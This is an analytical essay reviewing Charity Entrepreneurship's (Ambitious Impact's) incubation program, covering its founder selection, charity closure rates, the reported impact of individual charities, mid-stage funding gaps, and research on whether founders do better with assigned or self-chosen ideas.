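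CE revises its selection process every year according to which questions and stages correlated with the charities' results. This is a sensible way to improve the process, but a score adjusted to fit past charities will usually fit them better than it fits new ones. A fair test would compare the scores CE had given when it made its offers with ratings of the charities by outsiders who hadn't seen those scores. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to believe that CE's selection is much better than chance, but 0.7 is probably too high.

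### Would more founders help?

Savoie's post was mainly a warning to people who wanted to copy or expand CE. He guessed that fewer than 5% of people are suited to founding a nonprofit, and reported that the top 20% of CE's founders typically produce most of the impact. He estimated that going from 30 founders to 50 might raise the total impact by only 20%.

On those numbers, the 20 extra founders add 20% of the original total, or 1% each, while the first 30 average 3.3% each. Savoie assumed that the extra founders would be as good as the 20 accepted founders outside the top ten, so those 20 also contribute 1% each. The top ten must then produce the other 80%, or 8% each.

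| Group | Share of original impact | Per founder |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 of the first 30 | 80% | 8% |
| Other 20 of the first 30 | 20% | 1% |
| Next 20 | 20% | 1% |

The estimate depends on CE being able to recognize its best founders before they start. If one of the 20 extra people turned out as good as the top ten, the gain would be 27% instead of 20%. A selection system that leaves half the variance unexplained will probably miss a few people like that. But Savoie called his assumption generous, because in CE's experience the next applicants on the list are usually weaker than the people it accepts.

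A 20% gain has to be weighed against the two-thirds more founders it requires, who need about two-thirds more seed money and could all be doing other useful work. Savoie contrasts charities with Y Combinator, which can accept a lower average because it profits whenever the total value of its companies rises. Charities compete for a limited pool of donations, which don't reliably go to the best ones.

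Ambitious Impact (AIM) has since decided to grow anyway, and planned to go from launching about ten charities a year to launching 20 in 2026. This may be consistent with Savoie's estimate, which assumed a fixed pool of applicants, because AIM is trying to enlarge that pool, partly by working with the School for Moral Ambition, which encourages professionals to move into socially useful careers. Charity Entrepreneurship (CE) describes a shortage of "A+ founder talent" as the main limit on growth. But the trustees also admit that they don't fully understand why some charities do so much better than others, and say they are taking more "shots on goal" while they find out. Their uncertainty is a good reason to launch more charities, but it fits poorly with the idea that CE can already tell who the best founders are.

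### When co-founders fall out

A charity with a good idea and two capable founders can still fail because the founders don't work well together. Kagel told Coefficient Giving that this is a common reason teams with sound ideas fail. Some pairs break up, while others stay together but get less done than they should.

AIM now tries to make participants disagree earlier in the program and watches how constructively they settle it. It wants pairs that clearly won't work to split up quickly. Without early disagreements, the trial projects might mislead people, because two strangers who want a good partner have good reason to be polite for a few weeks. Both can still find someone else if they fall out in week three, but a year later the charity may have staff, government partners and patients who depend on it.

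Quarrels over training exercises are much milder than quarrels over whom to fire or whether to shut down, so AIM can't use the exercises to screen out every bad match. CE also tries to prevent conflict at the application stage, where it may reject a strong candidate because of a poor reference or signs that they are difficult to work with.

### Do founders really get an assigned idea?

Kagel estimates that about a quarter of new organizations depart from CE's guidance, which suggests that founders have some freedom. The first weeks are tightly structured, but she says that by the end the staff set people a large goal, give them two weeks and wish them luck.

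The figure is hard to interpret because it covers very different changes. It includes teams that launch with three founders instead of two, which may otherwise follow the research report exactly, and teams with a new theory of change, which may be running quite a different charity. If any of the departures concern only the team, the share that changes the idea itself must be below 25%. The estimate also leaves out changes made after the program ends. Most founders haven't tried their plan on anyone by then, and many plans change later.

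So most of CE's founders start with roughly the plan that the researchers gave them. "Assigned" is a little too strong a word, though, because they chose the plan from several that CE offered, spent weeks testing its assumptions with different partners, and sometimes asked for changes.

### Looking for specialists

Letting participants choose from a list doesn't work for an idea that none of them is able or willing to take on. In April 2026, *Introducing the Specialist Founder Track of Charity Entrepreneurship Incubation Program* (Ambitious Impact, 2026) announced a trial of recruiting people for two particular ideas. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Specialist Founder Track* says that both ideas meet the usual standard, but that the regular round left them out because they depend so heavily on the right founder. Specialists know which charity they will build before they arrive, and spend the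 program adapting the plan to a country.

One of the ideas is to persuade governments to spend foreign aid more effectively. AIM first recommended it in 2022, and founders from the program set up the Center for Effective Aid Policy, which closed in 2024. AIM says it closed because the founders were outsiders who had no relationships in the agencies they wanted to influence. It now wants someone who has spent years inside an aid agency or a closely related organization. It estimates that a single early policy win could avert a DALY for $60 to $314.

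The other is to get governments and food companies to reduce salt in processed food. AIM estimates that this would cost $1 per DALY in Indonesia, which is among the best cost-effectiveness estimates it has ever produced, yet it offered the idea to five cohorts in a row without finding the right founders. AIM blames its recruiting pool, since someone who first hears about salt policy during the program is unlikely to devote years to it. It wants people who have worked in or alongside health ministries or food regulators and already know the officials.

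This is a notable change, because seven months earlier AIM's co-founder had said that he used to overrate experience in a charity's field. The two views may both be right, since a generalist can learn to run a vaccination program but probably can't acquire ten years of contacts in a ministry within eight weeks. AIM expects to pair most specialists with a generalist, although it would consider a solo founder or two specialists who fit together exceptionally well.

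Another possible explanation is that some of the people who passed over the salt idea had good reasons to doubt it. They had come through a demanding selection process and were learning to judge charity ideas. An estimate of $1 per DALY depends on how likely a small charity is to change government policy, which is hard to know from the outside. Experienced health officials should be better at judging that, and if they also turn the idea down, AIM should reconsider its estimate.

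## Do the charities last, and how much good do they do?

Kagel told Coefficient Giving in July 2026 that about a quarter of CE's charities shut down in their first two years. She added that the number "could be higher", meaning that more of them should probably close.

Staying open is only one kind of success. Some charities survive for years without growing. Others grow but do less good than their donors and staff would have done elsewhere. CE cares most about how a charity compares with those alternatives, which is also the hardest thing to judge.

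### How many charities close?

CE used to give a slightly lower figure. CE's *After launch. How are CE charities progressing?* (2023) sorted the 23 charities of the time into three groups. About 40% were at least as cost-effective as the strongest charities in their fields. Another 40% were in a "steady state", doing some good, but either less than the best charities or an amount that was still unclear. The other 20% had closed or might close later. CE's *Summary of our charities' impact*, from when there were 27 charities, gives the same split, with about 80% surviving and about half of the survivors on track to lead their fields.

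Many of these charities were too young to judge. CE put every charity in the steady group for its first year, so the group would have included the five that launched in 2022. Two of those five closed in 2024.

AIM's page for donors, *Fund the next generation of the world's most effective charities*, still says that around 20% close within two years. CE had launched 31 projects by early 2024, and AIM added nine that spring, so about 40 were at least two years old when Kagel spoke. The difference between 20% and her figure of 25% is therefore only about two charities.

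Coefficient Giving's interviewer said that more than 50 of the charities were still active, which is hard to reconcile with either rate. If a quarter had closed, CE would have needed to launch about 67 for 50 to remain. In its trustees' report, Charity Entrepreneurship (2025) described nine charities as almost 20% of all it had launched, which implies a total of 45 to 50 in early 2025, so 50 is probably the number launched.

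Charity Entrepreneurship's *Our Track Record* lists founders by year, including those whose charities have closed, but does not note the closures. Later updates from AIM, its funders and the charities provide some of the missing information.

| Cohort | Active in 2025 or 2026 | Closed | Also launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Animal Advocacy Careers | | Fish Welfare Initiative, Good Policies (tobacco taxes), Happier Lives Institute, Suvita (vaccination) |
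| 2020 | LEEP, Family Empowerment Media | | Animal Ask, Canopie (mothers' mental health) |
| 2021 | Shrimp Welfare Project | | Centre for Alcohol Policy Solutions, High Impact Professionals, Training for Good |
| 2022 | CEARCH (research on new causes), Kaya Guides, Vida Plena (both depression) | Center for Effective Aid Policy, Maternal Health Initiative | |
| 2023 | Ansh (newborn care), Concentric Policies (tobacco and alcohol), HealthLearn (training for health workers), Healthy Futures Global (syphilis), Lafiya Nigeria (contraception), Spiro (tuberculosis) | | Animal Policy International |
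| Early 2024 | Access to Medicines Initiative, Learning Alliance (reading), NOVAH (domestic violence), Taimaka (malnutrition) | | five others |

The table stops there because later charities were less than two years old when Kagel gave her estimate. Charities in the last column may be doing well but have no recent update in these sources. Only the 2022 cohort is fully accounted for. Two of its five charities closed, which is a higher rate than Kagel's, but the sample is very small. If about ten charities have closed in all, the public list does not identify the others.

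### How much have the survivors grown?

The charities had together raised $22.5 million by January 2023 and about $68 million by 2026. In the year to April 2025, GiveWell gave $7.5 million to five of them. LEEP had programs in ten countries in early 2023 and has since expanded to more than 40.

Healthy Futures Global helps governments test pregnant women for syphilis. Its pilot raised testing rates from 14% to over 96%, according to a 2025 collection of updates published by Ambitious Impact. The Philippine health department then decided to offer the tests nationwide. Other charities are still small. Kaya Guides, which treats depression in India through WhatsApp videos and short weekly calls, had treated 1,145 people and was adding about 80 a month.

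AIM's totals for people and animals reached are less useful, partly because they disagree. In March 2026 Charity Entrepreneurship reported reaching more than 75 million people and 1 billion animals. Its page for the 2027 animal welfare round, which opened for applications that August, lists 35 million people and 10 billion animals, and it doesn't explain the difference. The trustees had already counted 47 million people a year earlier, so the 35 million figure is probably out of date. That can't explain the animal totals, since the later page's is ten times as large. Perhaps only one total includes animals that companies have promised to treat better.

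The number of people reached also doesn't show how much they benefited. Family Empowerment Media (FEM), which broadcasts radio programs about family planning in Nigeria, has about 35 million listeners, equal to nearly half of the 75 million. A commenter in Uganda told CE in 2023 that anyone with $10,000 could reach a million people there with any message. CE largely agreed, and said it had used the measure because the real impact of young charities is hard to assess. It expected many of them to need randomized trials.

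Even the listener counts were imprecise. The 2023 post gave the number of listeners reached in Nigeria as 15 million, but further down it said that FEM had reached about 5 million and built the capacity to reach 10 million more.

### The best results, and who estimated them

AIM cites LEEP more than any other charity. Eight months after starting work, LEEP secured a policy change on lead paint in Malawi, which CE expected to reduce lead poisoning in about 215,000 children and avert the equivalent of 43,000 DALYs. LEEP's own team estimated that this pilot cost $14 per DALY. Founders Pledge, which researches charities for entrepreneurs who want to donate, estimated that LEEP's work costs $1 per child protected, though AIM now gives the Founders Pledge figure as $1.66.

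The Malawi figures work out at 0.2 DALYs per child, so $14 per DALY is $2.80 per child. That is reasonably close to $1.66 per child, given how uncertain both numbers are and that they cover different stages of LEEP's work.

CE calculated that LEEP was 59 times as cost-effective as giving cash, by dividing GiveDirectly's estimated $836 per DALY by LEEP's $14. It warned that the two are not directly comparable, because GiveDirectly's program is much larger and far better studied. Most of LEEP's benefits are still to come. The total of 46.6 million children on AIM's donor page (Kagel says 50 million) is a projection that depends on whether governments enforce their rules and when they would have acted without LEEP.

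Ansh's results are easier to count. It trains and supplies nurses in Indian hospitals to provide kangaroo care, which reduces deaths among premature babies by roughly a third. Ansh estimates that it saved 150 lives in its first year, although AIM's donor page says only "over 100". It now treats more than 1,600 babies a month. According to AIM, GiveWell rates the program at 13 times GiveWell's benchmark for cost-effectiveness and has granted nearly $2 million to expand it. The case for Ansh is probably the strongest among AIM's best-known successes, because the treatment has good evidence behind it and an outside evaluator has funded the program.

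FEM's evidence is weaker. Contraceptive uptake in Kano state rose by 75% during a period that overlapped with its three-month pilot radio campaign. CE said this amounted to 250,000 new users and an estimated 200 fewer maternal deaths. But the rise may have had other causes, and CE described the link only as a correlation.

AIM's donor page and CE's earlier pages also differ on who estimated FEM's work at 22 times the value of cash. The donor page credits Founders Pledge, while the earlier pages credit FEM's own team and give the Founders Pledge figure as 26. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, thought the figure could be as high as 60. The attribution matters because a charity's estimate of its own work deserves more skepticism than an outsider's.

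Shrimp Welfare Project has by far the biggest numbers. It persuades retailers and farms to stun shrimp electrically before slaughter, so that they suffer less as they die. Early on, its staff estimated that each dollar could help about 625 shrimp. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Announcing our 2025 Charity Recommendations* (2025) credits it with commitments in 2024 that cover 1.74 billion shrimp a year, and with agreements to supply 17 stunning machines that would affect about 3.3 billion a year. It has already improved living conditions for 88 million shrimp through cleaner ponds and less crowding. Anyone comparing this with Ansh has to decide how much a shrimp can suffer and how much of that suffering stunning removes.

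Results further down the list are more modest. In 2023 the team at Kaya Guides thought the program could be 45 times as good as cash at improving well-being. By 2025 it was about 0.7 times as good, at $140 per person treated. The charity hoped to cut the cost to $25 per person by the end of 2026, which would make the program about five times as good as cash.

Vida Plena, which runs group therapy in Ecuador, had hoped to be at least eight times as cost-effective as cash transfers. It later estimated a cost of $1,232 per DALY, which is worse than CE's figure for GiveDirectly. It looks somewhat better than cash when measured in years of well-being, if the comparison Kaya Guides uses is right. Neither charity has failed, but forecasts of what a program will achieve at scale clearly need a large discount.

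### The Maternal Health Initiative

In 2022 CE recommended a charity that would train health workers to discuss contraception with women who had recently given birth. Babies born within two years of a previous pregnancy are about 18% more likely to die as newborns. Researchers had found that counseling at postnatal check-ups and child vaccination visits raised contraceptive use, by 15% in one trial. One of the charity's co-founders later recalled in Devex's *The case against funding postpartum family planning* that major institutions recommended this counseling as a "proven" practice.

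Two founders new to the field took up the idea and started the Maternal Health Initiative. They worked in northern Ghana with two local organizations. In an early test, the nurses and midwives learned the material but didn't use it consistently, so the founders redesigned the training. They then ran a formal pilot in six hospitals in late 2023, surveying 205 women before the training and 226 women six weeks after it.

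| | Postnatal check-ups | Child health clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Had one-to-one counseling | 18% → 40% | 28% → 56% |
| Used modern contraception, asked at the visit | 2% → 5% | 15% → 14% |
| Used modern contraception, asked by phone two weeks later | 0% → 22% | 15% → 14% |

The founders had hoped to raise contraceptive use by about ten percentage points, but at the child health clinics it didn't rise at all. The check-ups are harder to judge, because the jump to 22% comes from phone calls to 50 women before the training and 41 after it, and the founders didn't trust the result.

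They might have fixed the counseling, but they decided to close because the program probably wouldn't prevent many pregnancies even if it worked as planned. Nearly all the women at the check-ups were abstaining from sex, and nearly all were breastfeeding, which also makes pregnancy less likely. In surveys from 39 countries, this natural protection lasted more than 14 months on average. So a woman who starts using contraception soon after a birth may be guarding against a pregnancy that was very unlikely anyway.

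The founders then looked for studies of similar programs that had measured pregnancies as well as contraceptive use, and found three. Two showed no effect, and the third showed a 0.7% reduction in closely spaced pregnancies. The founders concluded that even the ten-point rise would not be worth the cost. They considered other projects in Ghana or in family planning, but other groups already did the most promising work, and one founder no longer wanted to work in the field. The founders chose to give the charity's remaining money to other organizations.

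Kagel says AIM is fairly happy with this failure. AIM asked whether the mistake lay in its own analysis or in the research it had relied on, and she blames the research, which tracked the wrong outcomes. That is mostly fair, since major health organizations had made the same mistake. But the decisive evidence came from further reading that the pilot had prompted. One of the studies that found no effect on pregnancy dates from 2021, before CE recommended the idea, although its authors gave that result a single line. A researcher with 80 hours could have found it. (It is of course much easier to know what to look for after hundreds of women have described their circumstances.)

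The lesson also applies to FEM, since the estimate of 200 fewer maternal deaths depends on the assumption that more contraception means fewer pregnancies. That assumption is safer for FEM, because radio reaches women in general, not only those who have just given birth. The Maternal Health Initiative's founders still thought mass media was promising for family planning.

### Was it the idea or the team?

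Kagel distinguishes idea failures, where the program would not be cost-effective even if the team ran it perfectly, from execution failures, where a good team could have made the program work but the actual team didn't.

The Maternal Health Initiative is the clearest example of a charity whose idea failed, although its founders also made mistakes. They tested two versions of the program when one would have been easier to do well, and they spent too much time building the organization.

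The other 2022 charity to close is much harder to classify. The Center for Effective Aid Policy started with $160,000 and tried to get European governments to spend foreign aid more effectively. It failed to stop a cut to Swedish aid, but later held meetings in several parliaments and an event with almost 300 attendees. Two Dutch parties promised in their election programs to send a larger share of aid to the poorest countries. Then progress stalled, with officials listening politely and agreeing on next steps but not taking them.

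The director's post-mortem gives reasons of both kinds. Countries commit much of their aid budgets years in advance, and hundreds of established charities compete for the rest. The center's briefings were also not good enough, neither founder had worked in foreign aid, and one left after the birth of his first child. The director had lost motivation and put off important emails. He thought poor execution might explain the whole failure, or that both kinds of reason might have contributed a good deal.

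Ambitious Impact blames the choice of founders. That could be right, but it would be hard to disprove, because an incubator can always blame a bad result on the founders and keep believing in the idea. The Maternal Health Initiative's founders avoided this problem by working out how much good the program would do if it succeeded.

### Are the success rates too good to be true?

When CE published its 40/40/20 split, one commenter called the success rates "implausibly good". The commenter argued that most of the charities were small and young, and that charities tend to become more cost-effective as they grow and learn. The commenter added that many charities do no good and some do harm, so most new ones would probably fall short even if CE did its job perfectly. The commenter also noted that the post was inviting people to apply to the program.

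Another reader, who would have expected a success rate closer to 5%, worried that the reasoning was circular. CE picks ideas that it has researched and judged highly cost-effective. If it later uses the same research to judge the charities, they will look highly cost-effective unless the founders run them badly.

Savoie agreed that this was a real concern and said outside evaluation was the remedy. If organizations with no stake in CE, such as GiveWell and Founders Pledge, regularly rank its charities among the best, CE isn't the only judge of its own work. He also thought charities should succeed more often than companies, because few charities compete to do the most good per dollar and CE doesn't expect its charities to become huge. A charity with a budget of $1 million a year and twice the cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's top charities would count as a success for CE, while a company of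 that size would matter little to Y Combinator. He guessed that only about one in 25 of CE's charities would have a serious chance of success if size mattered as much as it does for companies.

That answers part of the objection, but the same reader pointed out that outside evaluators often rely on the same published research as CE. The Maternal Health Initiative was later an example of this. An evaluator in 2022 who judged the program by contraceptive uptake would probably have approved of it, as would much of the field.

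GiveWell has funded nine of the charities, or almost 20%, which is about half of the 40% that CE claimed. GiveWell's share can understate how many charities are very good, because GiveWell doesn't fund animal welfare and so could never have supported Shrimp Welfare Project. It can also overstate the number, because GiveWell sometimes funds a young charity that it doesn't yet consider one of the best, as it did with Charity Science Health. It seems reasonable to believe that at least a fifth of the charities are very good, and to treat 40% as a hopeful estimate.

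### Who has checked the program as a whole?

Evaluators have looked at individual charities, but those evaluations don't measure whether the incubator is worth its cost. Giving What We Can states in *AIM* that it knows of no impact-focused evaluator that has directly assessed the program.

The judgment of AIM's funders is the nearest thing to an outside evaluation. Open Philanthropy's *Ambitious Impact — Farm Animal Welfare Charity Incubator (2024)* records a grant of about $1.3 million to create new animal charities, following earlier support in 2022. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was presumably satisfied, since it gave again, but it hasn't published an analysis that outsiders could check. Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, supplied about 45% of AIM's income in the year to March 2025.

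AIM tries to estimate its charities' counterfactual impact. Kagel says AIM considers how many people or animals each charity helped, and by how much, and divides that by the cost. It also tries to allow for what the money and staff could have achieved elsewhere.

AIM relies heavily on the charities' own data, which can mislead even when everyone is honest. In Ghana, the Maternal Health Initiative's team attended a session and saw that nobody used the charity's materials, yet both health workers and patients reported that staff had used them.

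To make its estimates more consistent, AIM hired Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), a nonprofit that runs trials of anti-poverty programs. IPA's *Optimizing Cost-Effectiveness for Impact-Driven Charities* describes a standardized method for comparing charities that is flexible enough to cover both fish farms and clinics. IPA tested the method on three charities, adjusted it after each test, and worked out what it would cost to use more widely.

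The method includes sensitivity analysis, in which an analyst changes one assumption at a time to see how much the result changes. Suppose a charity like the Maternal Health Initiative persuades 100 women to use contraception. If 30 of them would otherwise have become pregnant too soon, it prevents 30 risky pregnancies. If only three would have, each prevented pregnancy costs ten times as much. An analyst who tried both numbers would know to check this assumption before paying for a pilot. IPA was working for AIM, though, and it built a tool for making estimates but hasn't published a verdict on the program.

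An independent check would be useful because some of CE's claims are inconsistent. In its summary, CE says that the average co-founder does as much good as someone who donates about $380,000 a year to GiveWell's top charities, and that the best third of founders do about four times as much. If the best third did four times as much good as the average founder, they would account for 133% of the total, and the other two thirds would have to be doing net harm. CE may have meant that the typical founder does as much good as a $380,000 donor, in which case the true average is higher. On the same page, CE calls such estimates "very rough best guesses".

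A proper evaluation would also have to count AIM's own costs. AIM spent £3.95 million in the year to March 2025, when it launched nine charities through its main program. Some of that money paid for other work, such as training grantmakers and starting five organizations that raise money for effective charities. The evaluator would also need to find out what the founders would have done otherwise and whether the donors would have given to something equally good.

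### Money after the first year

A charity's budget grows quickly once its seed grant runs out. Charity Entrepreneurship put the typical budget at $150,000 for the first year, $250,000 for the second and $400,000 for the third. The average charity needs about $2 million in total for years two to five.

Seed grants for ten charities come to $1.5 million, and those charities then need $20 million over the following four years. If CE keeps launching ten a year, it will eventually have four groups in their second to fifth years, which together need up to $20 million a year. If a quarter of the charities close by the end of their second year, the annual total falls to between $15 million and $16 million. If AIM kept launching 20 a year, as it planned for 2026, the annual total would double.

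Few donors suit this stage. GiveWell doesn't choose top charities that can use only $1 million a year, and governments rarely consider such young organizations. Savoie thought the same donors fund both stages and can cover seed grants only because those are so much smaller. AIM calls the middle years a "valley of death", and D-Prize, which gives new organizations $20,000 to get started, has also found that those years are the hardest.

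AIM has found some of the money. In March 2025 it secured a partnership that provides $500,000 a year for three years to charities between one and three years old. It also runs four funding circles, in which donors look for projects together, and they gave out $5.8 million in the year to March 2025. One year of the partnership, the circles' grants and GiveWell's $7.5 million add up to $13.8 million, which isn't far below the need. But the funding circles also support charities from outside AIM, and more than half of the total went to the five charities that GiveWell chose, so much less is available to the others.

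The shortage has limited what AIM launches. CE had promising ideas in mental health and people who wanted to found charities based on them, but it wasn't confident that anyone would fund the second year, so it helped set up a funding circle for the field. AIM also says it used to launch only two to four animal charities a year because it lacked talent and mid-stage money was scarce. It says both problems are now easing.

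Funding also makes the closure rate harder to interpret. A good charity may close because it is too big for seed donors but too small for large funders, and a mediocre one may survive because its founders are good at raising money.

### Should more of them close?

Kagel thinks a high failure rate is best for what she calls a hits-based portfolio, in which a few great successes make up for many failures. If a charity misses its benchmarks, she wants it to close so that its money and staff can go to something better. She sees the real failures as charities that carry on for too long with middling results.

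The mid-stage figures support her. If four of every ten new charities settle into a steady state, and each needs $2 million to reach the end of its fifth year, those four use $8 million that could have gone to stronger charities. Closing early also frees people for other work. One of the Maternal Health Initiative's founders joined AIM's senior staff in 2024, and one of its employees co-founded another charity the same year.

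When a reader suggested in 2023 that CE should take on riskier projects and accept more failures, CE replied that weaker charities might take funding from stronger ones. That worry mostly disappears if the weak ones close quickly, but founders have strong reasons to keep going, since they have staff to pay and donors who believe in them.

However, it can be hard to tell a middling charity from one that needs more time. GiveWell had doubts about Fortify Health for years before it turned out well. Kaya Guides would have failed a test against cash in 2025, but its costs may fall a lot as it grows. The Center for Effective Aid Policy's director thought that five to eight years of sustained effort might have changed the result, but he didn't want to spend donors' money on a project he no longer believed in.

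A two-year deadline suits charities that deliver a service, because they can count patients or vaccinations within months. It suits policy work less well, and AIM wants to do more policy work. LEEP got its first result in eight months, but a campaign on aid or taxes may have to wait for an election. For charities running such campaigns, AIM would have to agree in advance on an earlier sign of progress. Meetings with officials are a poor one, as the Center for Effective Aid Policy found.

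## Do founders do better with their own ideas or with assigned ones?

When a charity closes, AIM asks whether the cause was the idea or the founders. It's harder to find out whether the same founders would have done better with their own idea. People may work harder on an idea they came up with, and may know things about it that a researcher can't learn in 80 hours. But they may also be slower to admit that it isn't working.

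To test this properly, an incubator would have to choose at random which founders get a researched idea and which use their own. The closest substitutes are an experiment with students and several studies of companies.

### An experiment with student teams

In *Organizing Entrepreneurial Teams* (2023), Boss, Dahlander and colleagues studied 939 engineering students in a compulsory business course at a German university in 2016 and 2017. The students formed 310 teams, mostly of three. Each team had 11 weeks to produce a pitch deck, the short set of slides a startup shows investors.

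The researchers decided at random which students could choose their teammates, their idea, both or neither. Students who chose their own teammates walked around a hallway until they had a team, which took 13 minutes on average. Teams that didn't choose their idea received a one-page description of a problem and a possible solution, drawn at random from a set of 15.

Forty entrepreneurs and investors judged the decks without seeing the students' names, with three judges reading each deck. They rated its novelty, feasibility, market potential and chance of success, and estimated how likely they were to invite the team to a meeting. They also divided an imaginary $1 million among the decks they had read. The researchers combined these six measures into one score, expressed in standard deviations relative to the teams that chose neither.

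| What the team chose | Simple average | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Teammates only | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Idea only | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The adjusted estimates allow for differences between mentors, judges and semesters, and for the order in which judges read the decks. A gain of 0.40 would move a team from the middle of the group to roughly the 66th percentile. By the adjusted estimates, judges gave a typical team $31,092 of their imaginary money if it chose only its idea, and $14,103 if it chose neither.

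The size of the effect is uncertain because the adjustment changes it a lot. The adjustment is reasonable, since each mentor taught only two of the four groups in a given semester and a good mentor could make a group look better than it was. In the simple averages, choosing an idea barely improved feasibility (0.02) or the chance of success (0.07). Most of the benefit was in novelty (0.47) and the imaginary investment (0.36). Even after adjustment, the gain in feasibility was small enough to be due to chance.

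Novelty matters less to a charity incubator than to an investor. AIM deliberately repeated something that had already worked when it launched a second organization to provide kangaroo care.

The students' ideas don't seem to have been better than the researchers' ideas. Boss and colleagues had 15 ideas of each kind written up in the same format and asked 20 people online to rate them, and the ratings didn't differ significantly. The test was small and the raters weren't investors, but it suggests that teams did more with an idea of similar quality when they had picked it.

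### Why complete freedom didn't help

Teams that chose both their teammates and their idea scored 0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from the score of teams that chose neither. If the benefits of the two choices had been additive, they would have scored about 0.60.

Students who could choose their teammates tended to pick people they already knew, and the members of their teams were more alike in gender and subject of study. Boss and colleagues suspected that such teams lacked the variety to develop an idea well, but found only weak evidence for this.

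Boss and colleagues found more support for overconfidence. At the end of the course, teams that had chosen both their teammates and their idea rated their own chance of success about 14 percentage points higher than teams that had chosen neither rated theirs. The judges rated their chance only about 2 points higher, a difference that could be due to luck. Boss and colleagues think that a group of friends with their own idea may feel satisfied too early and stop looking for problems. That is plausible, but they didn't observe these teams working less, and attendance was about the same in all four groups.

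CE's program doesn't match any of the four groups, since its participants have some choice of idea and partner, and the partners are usually strangers. CE's founders probably lose less than the students with assigned ideas did, because they can avoid an idea that doesn't suit them.

### The jockey and the horse

Investors have long argued about whether to bet on the jockey (the founders) or the horse (the business). Research on this question helps to show how much the choice of idea matters, but it can't show who should choose, because the founders studied mostly ran businesses they had chosen themselves.

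Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg (2009), in *Should Investors Bet on the Jockey or the Horse?*, followed 50 companies from an early business plan to their public offering and, where possible, for about three years afterward. Only one company changed its main line of business, but many replaced their chief executive. The chief executive from the business plan was still in place at 72% of the companies when they went public and at 44% by the last report. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that investors should put somewhat more weight on the business, because a company can replace a poor manager more easily than a poor idea.

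Kaplan and his coauthors studied only companies that went public. If failed companies stuck to their ideas just as firmly, sticking to an idea isn't what made the others succeed. The typical company was nearly two years old at the time of its business plan, so the study would miss any earlier change of direction. In Chicago Booth's *Bet on the Horse*, Kaplan said "raw start-ups" might be an exception, and a new charity is at that early stage.

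The study's definition of a change was also strict, requiring a company to offer markedly different products or sell to completely different customers. By that standard, the Maternal Health Initiative didn't change its business when it redesigned its training for nurses. Founders can make many important decisions without leaving the original idea, and CE's founders do.

Investors seem to care more about the founders than the idea. The 885 venture capitalists surveyed in *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues) ranked the management team above the product or technology. *Attracting Early Stage Investors* (Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws, 2014) tested how investors behave. In the summer of 2013, the researchers sent about 17,000 emails about 21 real startups to nearly 4,500 investors on AngelList, a website where startups look for money. Every email described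 the startup's idea, but the researchers randomly showed or hid impressive facts about its founders, its progress (such as sales or users) and its existing investors.

Of the investors who opened an email, 16.5% clicked to learn more. Including facts about the founders raised that rate by 2.2 percentage points, while the other facts had no clear effect. Investors who specialized in the startup's field responded to facts about the founders as strongly as other investors did. Bernstein told Zimmerman that these specialists could judge the idea for themselves, so they were probably looking for people who could carry it out (*Shai Bernstein*, a 2015 summary published by Stanford).

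But every email included the idea, so the experiment couldn't measure how much investors cared about it. It also measured only investors' interest, not whether the companies succeeded.

*Venture Capital Start-up Selection* (Jang and Kaplan, 2025) helps reconcile these results. It uses data on more than 8,000 startups that one Chicago venture capital firm considered between 2015 and 2021. The firm had scored 366 of them on their team, market, product and prospects for a sale or further funding. Startups with high team scores were more likely to raise at least $1 million, but no more likely to raise over $10 million. The market and product scores were better at predicting which startups raised the larger amounts and which survived.

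The results are noisy and come from a single firm, but they make sense. Impressive founders can win over early investors, while later success depends more on whether the business is good. Something similar could be true of charities. CE's reported correlation of 0.7 between its selection scores and its charities' results covers only the first two years, when a charity still depends largely on early donors' confidence, and the idea may matter more by year five.

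### Companies built on someone else's idea

The closest commercial equivalent to CE is a venture studio, which develops and tests an idea before recruiting people to build the company. Esbri, a Swedish entrepreneurship research institute, describes this as the reverse of the usual order in its summary of a study of 16 studios.

*The Influence of Differences Between Venture Studios* covers 350 studios in 34 countries. Which studio created a company accounted for about 30% of the variation in company outcomes (sales, staff, and whether the company was sold or went public), more than country or industry did. Some studios are evidently much better than others, but this may be because they pick better founders or raise more money, not because they pick better ideas. Comparing studios with each other also can't show whether their founders would have done better on their own.

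Comparing studios' success rates with those of ordinary startups wouldn't settle the question either, because a studio can drop a weak idea before starting a company. Founders often discover that their idea is weak after starting the company, which then counts as a failure. CE can also drop weak ideas early, which makes its survival rate look better next to that of charities in general.

Entrepreneur First, a startup program, recruits individuals who don't yet have a company, and they look for a partner and an idea during the program. Its record would show what carefully selected people can do with ideas they find themselves, but not whether they would do better with assigned ones, because it has no comparable group who were assigned ideas. Its successes could be due to the selection.

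Accelerators mostly take companies that already have an idea. Knowledge at Wharton's *Do Accelerators Improve Startup Success Rates?* describes research by Assenova and Amit, which found that startups that went through accelerators had, on average, more revenue, more full-time staff and a larger total wage bill. An accelerator might also help by persuading the founders of weak companies to give up sooner, as Kagel wants some of CE's charities to do. Averages can't show whether this happens. If the weakest companies closed, the average for the rest would rise even if none of them had improved.

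### Motivation, knowledge and letting go

The evidence that motivation helps explain the benefit of choosing an idea comes mainly from the student experiment, and even that evidence is indirect. Boss and colleagues found that a better fit between the idea and the team's interests and skills explained about 13% of that benefit. They attribute part of the rest to motivation, but they didn't have a reliable measure of it.

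A student on a compulsory course has little reason to care about a stranger's idea. CE's founders applied to work on one, and many of them care more about how many people or animals they help than about who thought of the idea. Motivation probably affects which of CE's ideas founders take on more than it affects how hard they work afterward. Five cohorts of capable people passed over the salt charity, and an unwilling founder would probably not have run it well.

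The experiment is weak evidence about private knowledge, because most undergraduates have little of it, while experienced people may have a lot. Bhide, cited by Kaplan and colleagues, studied 100 of the fastest-growing private companies in the United States and found that many of the founders had copied or modified an idea from a previous job. Someone who has worked in a health ministry may likewise know about a problem that never appears in published research. CE found that many applicants' ideas were weaker than its own, but most of those applicants were probably not specialists. AIM's new specialist track brings in people with such knowledge, but AIM still chooses the idea for them.

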